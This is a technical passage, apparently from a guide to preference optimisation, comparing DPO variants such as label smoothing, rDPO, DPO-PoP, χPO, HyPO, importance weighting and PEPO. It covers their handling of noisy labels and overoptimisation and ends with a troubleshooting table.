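L = E[( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )²].

The distillation loss is zero when the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in score. This gives a response that always wins a finite target, which it lacks in DPO. In the bread example, the answers scored 9, 7 and 3. At β = 1, distillation raises the log-odds of the best answer by 2 against the second best and by 6 against the worst, and then stops. IPO also has a finite target, but in distillation the target depends on the size of the quality gap.

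The policy also inherits the reward model's errors, including any bias towards long answers. One defence is to train several reward models and rely on the more pessimistic ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Fisch's group as part of the evidence that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation.

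### Losses for noisy labels

Suppose that a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, and write m for the margin. Label smoothing mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

For ε = 0.1 the loss is lowest at m = log 9 = 2.20, and beyond that the gradient changes sign. Smoothing therefore also keeps margins from growing without limit on pairs with a single label.

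A loss known as rDPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, subtracts the second term instead:

L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random labelling errors, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, whereas the label-smoothed loss does not. But it has the opposite effect on drift from label smoothing. Its gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is DPO's weight plus a constant (0.125 at ε = 0.1). Where labels conflict, the constant's contributions to the gradient cancel on average. On a pair that a large network can memorise, its contribution doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so the margin keeps growing. Label smoothing is therefore safer when KL divergence is the main concern.

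Neither loss helps with systematic errors, such as those of a judge that prefers long answers.

### Adaptive margins

Another family of losses subtracts an offset from the margin, −log σ(m − offset), and makes the offset larger for pairs with a clearer preference. The offset can come from scores, but people and models often assign scores inconsistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect a different kind of label: an annotator looks at two preference pairs and picks the one with the stronger preference. Their loss, DPO-PoP, uses the margin of the weaker pair as the offset for the stronger one:

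L = −E[log σ( m_strong − clip(m_weak, 0, M) )].

The clipping keeps the offset between 0 and a maximum M. The offset comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy. No gradient flows through it, because otherwise training could lower the loss by getting the weaker pair wrong.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, trained on UltraFeedback with preference pairs derived from the dataset's scores. Win rates against plain DPO were measured with a reward model.

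| Offset | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed at 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Difference in scores | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP, pairs matched at random | 62.4% | 14.2% |

When GPT-4.1 mini supplied the comparisons for 5,000 pairs, DPO-PoP had a 62.2% win rate against DPO, and the score-based offset had 56.9%. A version of DPO-PoP in which every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one ordered 80% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for DPO, but its win rate was only 57.8%. Learning the weak preferences seems to have made it learn the strong ones less well.

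An offset increases how far the policy must move before a pair's weight falls. At β = 0.1, an offset of 1 adds 10 nats to the required difference in log-ratios. Adaptive margins therefore suit data in which clear preferences have too little influence, but they don't restrain a policy that already drifts too far from the reference model.

### χ² regularisation

KL divergence rises slowly when a policy makes a rare response very common, because it contains only the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The χ² divergence, the policy's average of z minus 1, contains the ratio itself. χPO, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises both divergences. In the code it amounts to replacing log z in the DPO loss with

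φ(z) = log z + z,

along with a limit on the size of the resulting margin.

Suppose that at β = 0.1 a pair needs a margin of 2, and that the policy reaches it only by raising the probability of the chosen response. Under DPO, log z must be 20, so the response becomes about 500 million times as likely. Under χPO, log z + z must rise by 20 from its starting value of 1, so the response becomes about 18 times as likely. When a response becomes much less likely, z is close to zero and φ behaves like the logarithm. χPO therefore limits how far the loss rewards making a response more likely, but it does little to stop rejected responses from becoming less likely, and displacement can still occur.

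In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation experiments at β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier remedy that prevented overoptimisation. The performance of DPO and the others peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. But on the helpful-harmless data, χPO's win rate was 67.2%, below DPO's 71.1%, so χPO may also have prevented some improvement. χPO's theoretical guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the dataset's responses, which is not true of UltraFeedback.

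### Restraint on the policy's own samples

Changes to the loss on fixed pairs still leave most of the policy's output unconstrained. HyPO, the method with which Song and colleagues reduced the divergence and improved the summaries in their Pythia experiments, adds a KL penalty to DPO:

L = L_DPO + λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

Yuan and colleagues also shorten Hybrid-DPO to "HyPO", but the methods are unrelated. The fresh responses for the second term need neither labels nor a reward model. The method cannot correct faulty labels, and it adds another setting to tune, λ.

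HyPO is considerably slower than plain DPO because it has to generate new responses. A DPO step processes all the tokens of a finished response at once, whereas writing a new response of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the policy, one after another. The reference model then has to score the result. Song and colleagues think HyPO preserves DPO's efficiency, while Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of approach as computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings. HyPO takes much less computation than PPO, which also needs a reward model and often a further network to estimate future reward.

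Importance weighting tries to get the same effect from the existing pairs. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

w = min( [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], ε ).

(The paper prints "max", but it describes ε as an upper limit, which requires "min".) If the reference model wrote both responses, then without the cap the weighted average equals the average over the current policy's responses. The cap prevents a few pairs from dominating but introduces some bias.

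The weights fall quickly in practice. If the chosen response has gained 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 15, w is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. If they have lost 10 and 30 nats, w is e⁻⁴⁰. In both cases the pair contributes almost nothing, so the method works largely as automatic early stopping. In the summarisation runs with a small β, the divergence levelled off at about 30 nats, while it kept rising with other methods. On the helpful-harmless data, the win rate was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The method requires no extra sampling, but when other models wrote the responses, the weights no longer correct for the right distribution.

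Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for that situation. It splits the dataset into L parts and trains a separate low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) on each, with a slightly modified DPO loss. The final policy favours responses on which the adapters agree:

π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of [ π_ℓ(y|x) · e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)) ],

where ζ_ℓ(x) puts the adapters' implicit rewards on a common scale. Suppose that ζ is zero and that two adapters give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Only one adapter liked the third response, so its probability stays low.

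The researchers prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the dataset covers well, even when the distribution that produced the data is unknown. The proof treats every response as a separate item, and the number of preference pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens, so no real dataset is large enough for the guarantee to apply to a language model.

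The experiments are more encouraging. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once L was large enough. At their best epochs, the methods had these win rates against the starting model:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Training PEPO takes about as long as one DPO run, because each adapter sees only its share of the data, but generating each token requires running all L adapters. Exact sampling also discards some drafts. In the example, the minima sum to 0.7, so 30% of drafts are discarded, and this share grows as the adapters disagree more. The experiments in the table used a faster approximation that combines the adapters token by token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it can only be the last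 stage of training.

| Method | New responses during training | Extra cost in use | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | At every step | None | Enough samples to estimate the KL gradient |
| Importance weighting | None | None | The reference model wrote the pairs |
| PEPO, token by token | None | L adapters for every token | Enough data for each adapter |
| PEPO, exact sampling | None | L adapters, plus discarded drafts | Adapters that mostly agree |

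### From symptom to first remedy

It is best to change one thing at a time and to compare runs by win rate and KL divergence on the policy's own samples, because losses and margins are not comparable across methods.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| KL rises fast from the first steps | The learning rate is too high, or β is so small that the weights never fall | Halve the learning rate; then double β |
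| KL keeps rising after the win rate has levelled off | Pairs with one-sided labels still widen their margins | Keep the earlier checkpoint; then try IPO or label smoothing |
| Chosen likelihood falls, and good responses become rarer in samples | The two responses are too similar | Inspect the pairs with the highest length-normalised CHES scores; then try DPO-Positive |
| Chosen likelihood falls, but samples are as good as before or better | Probability has moved to other good responses | Change nothing, and keep sampling |
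| Length grows | Chosen responses are longer, or β is very small | Balance the lengths in the data; then try SimPO |
| Margin rises while quality falls | Overoptimisation on responses outside the data | Return to the best checkpoint; then add HyPO's KL term |
| Samples become repetitive or broken | β is too small, or the rejected responses are very improbable | Raise β; then replace some rejected responses with the model's own |
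| Loss hardly falls and samples hardly change | The quality gap is tiny, or β is too large | Check the gap; then halve β |
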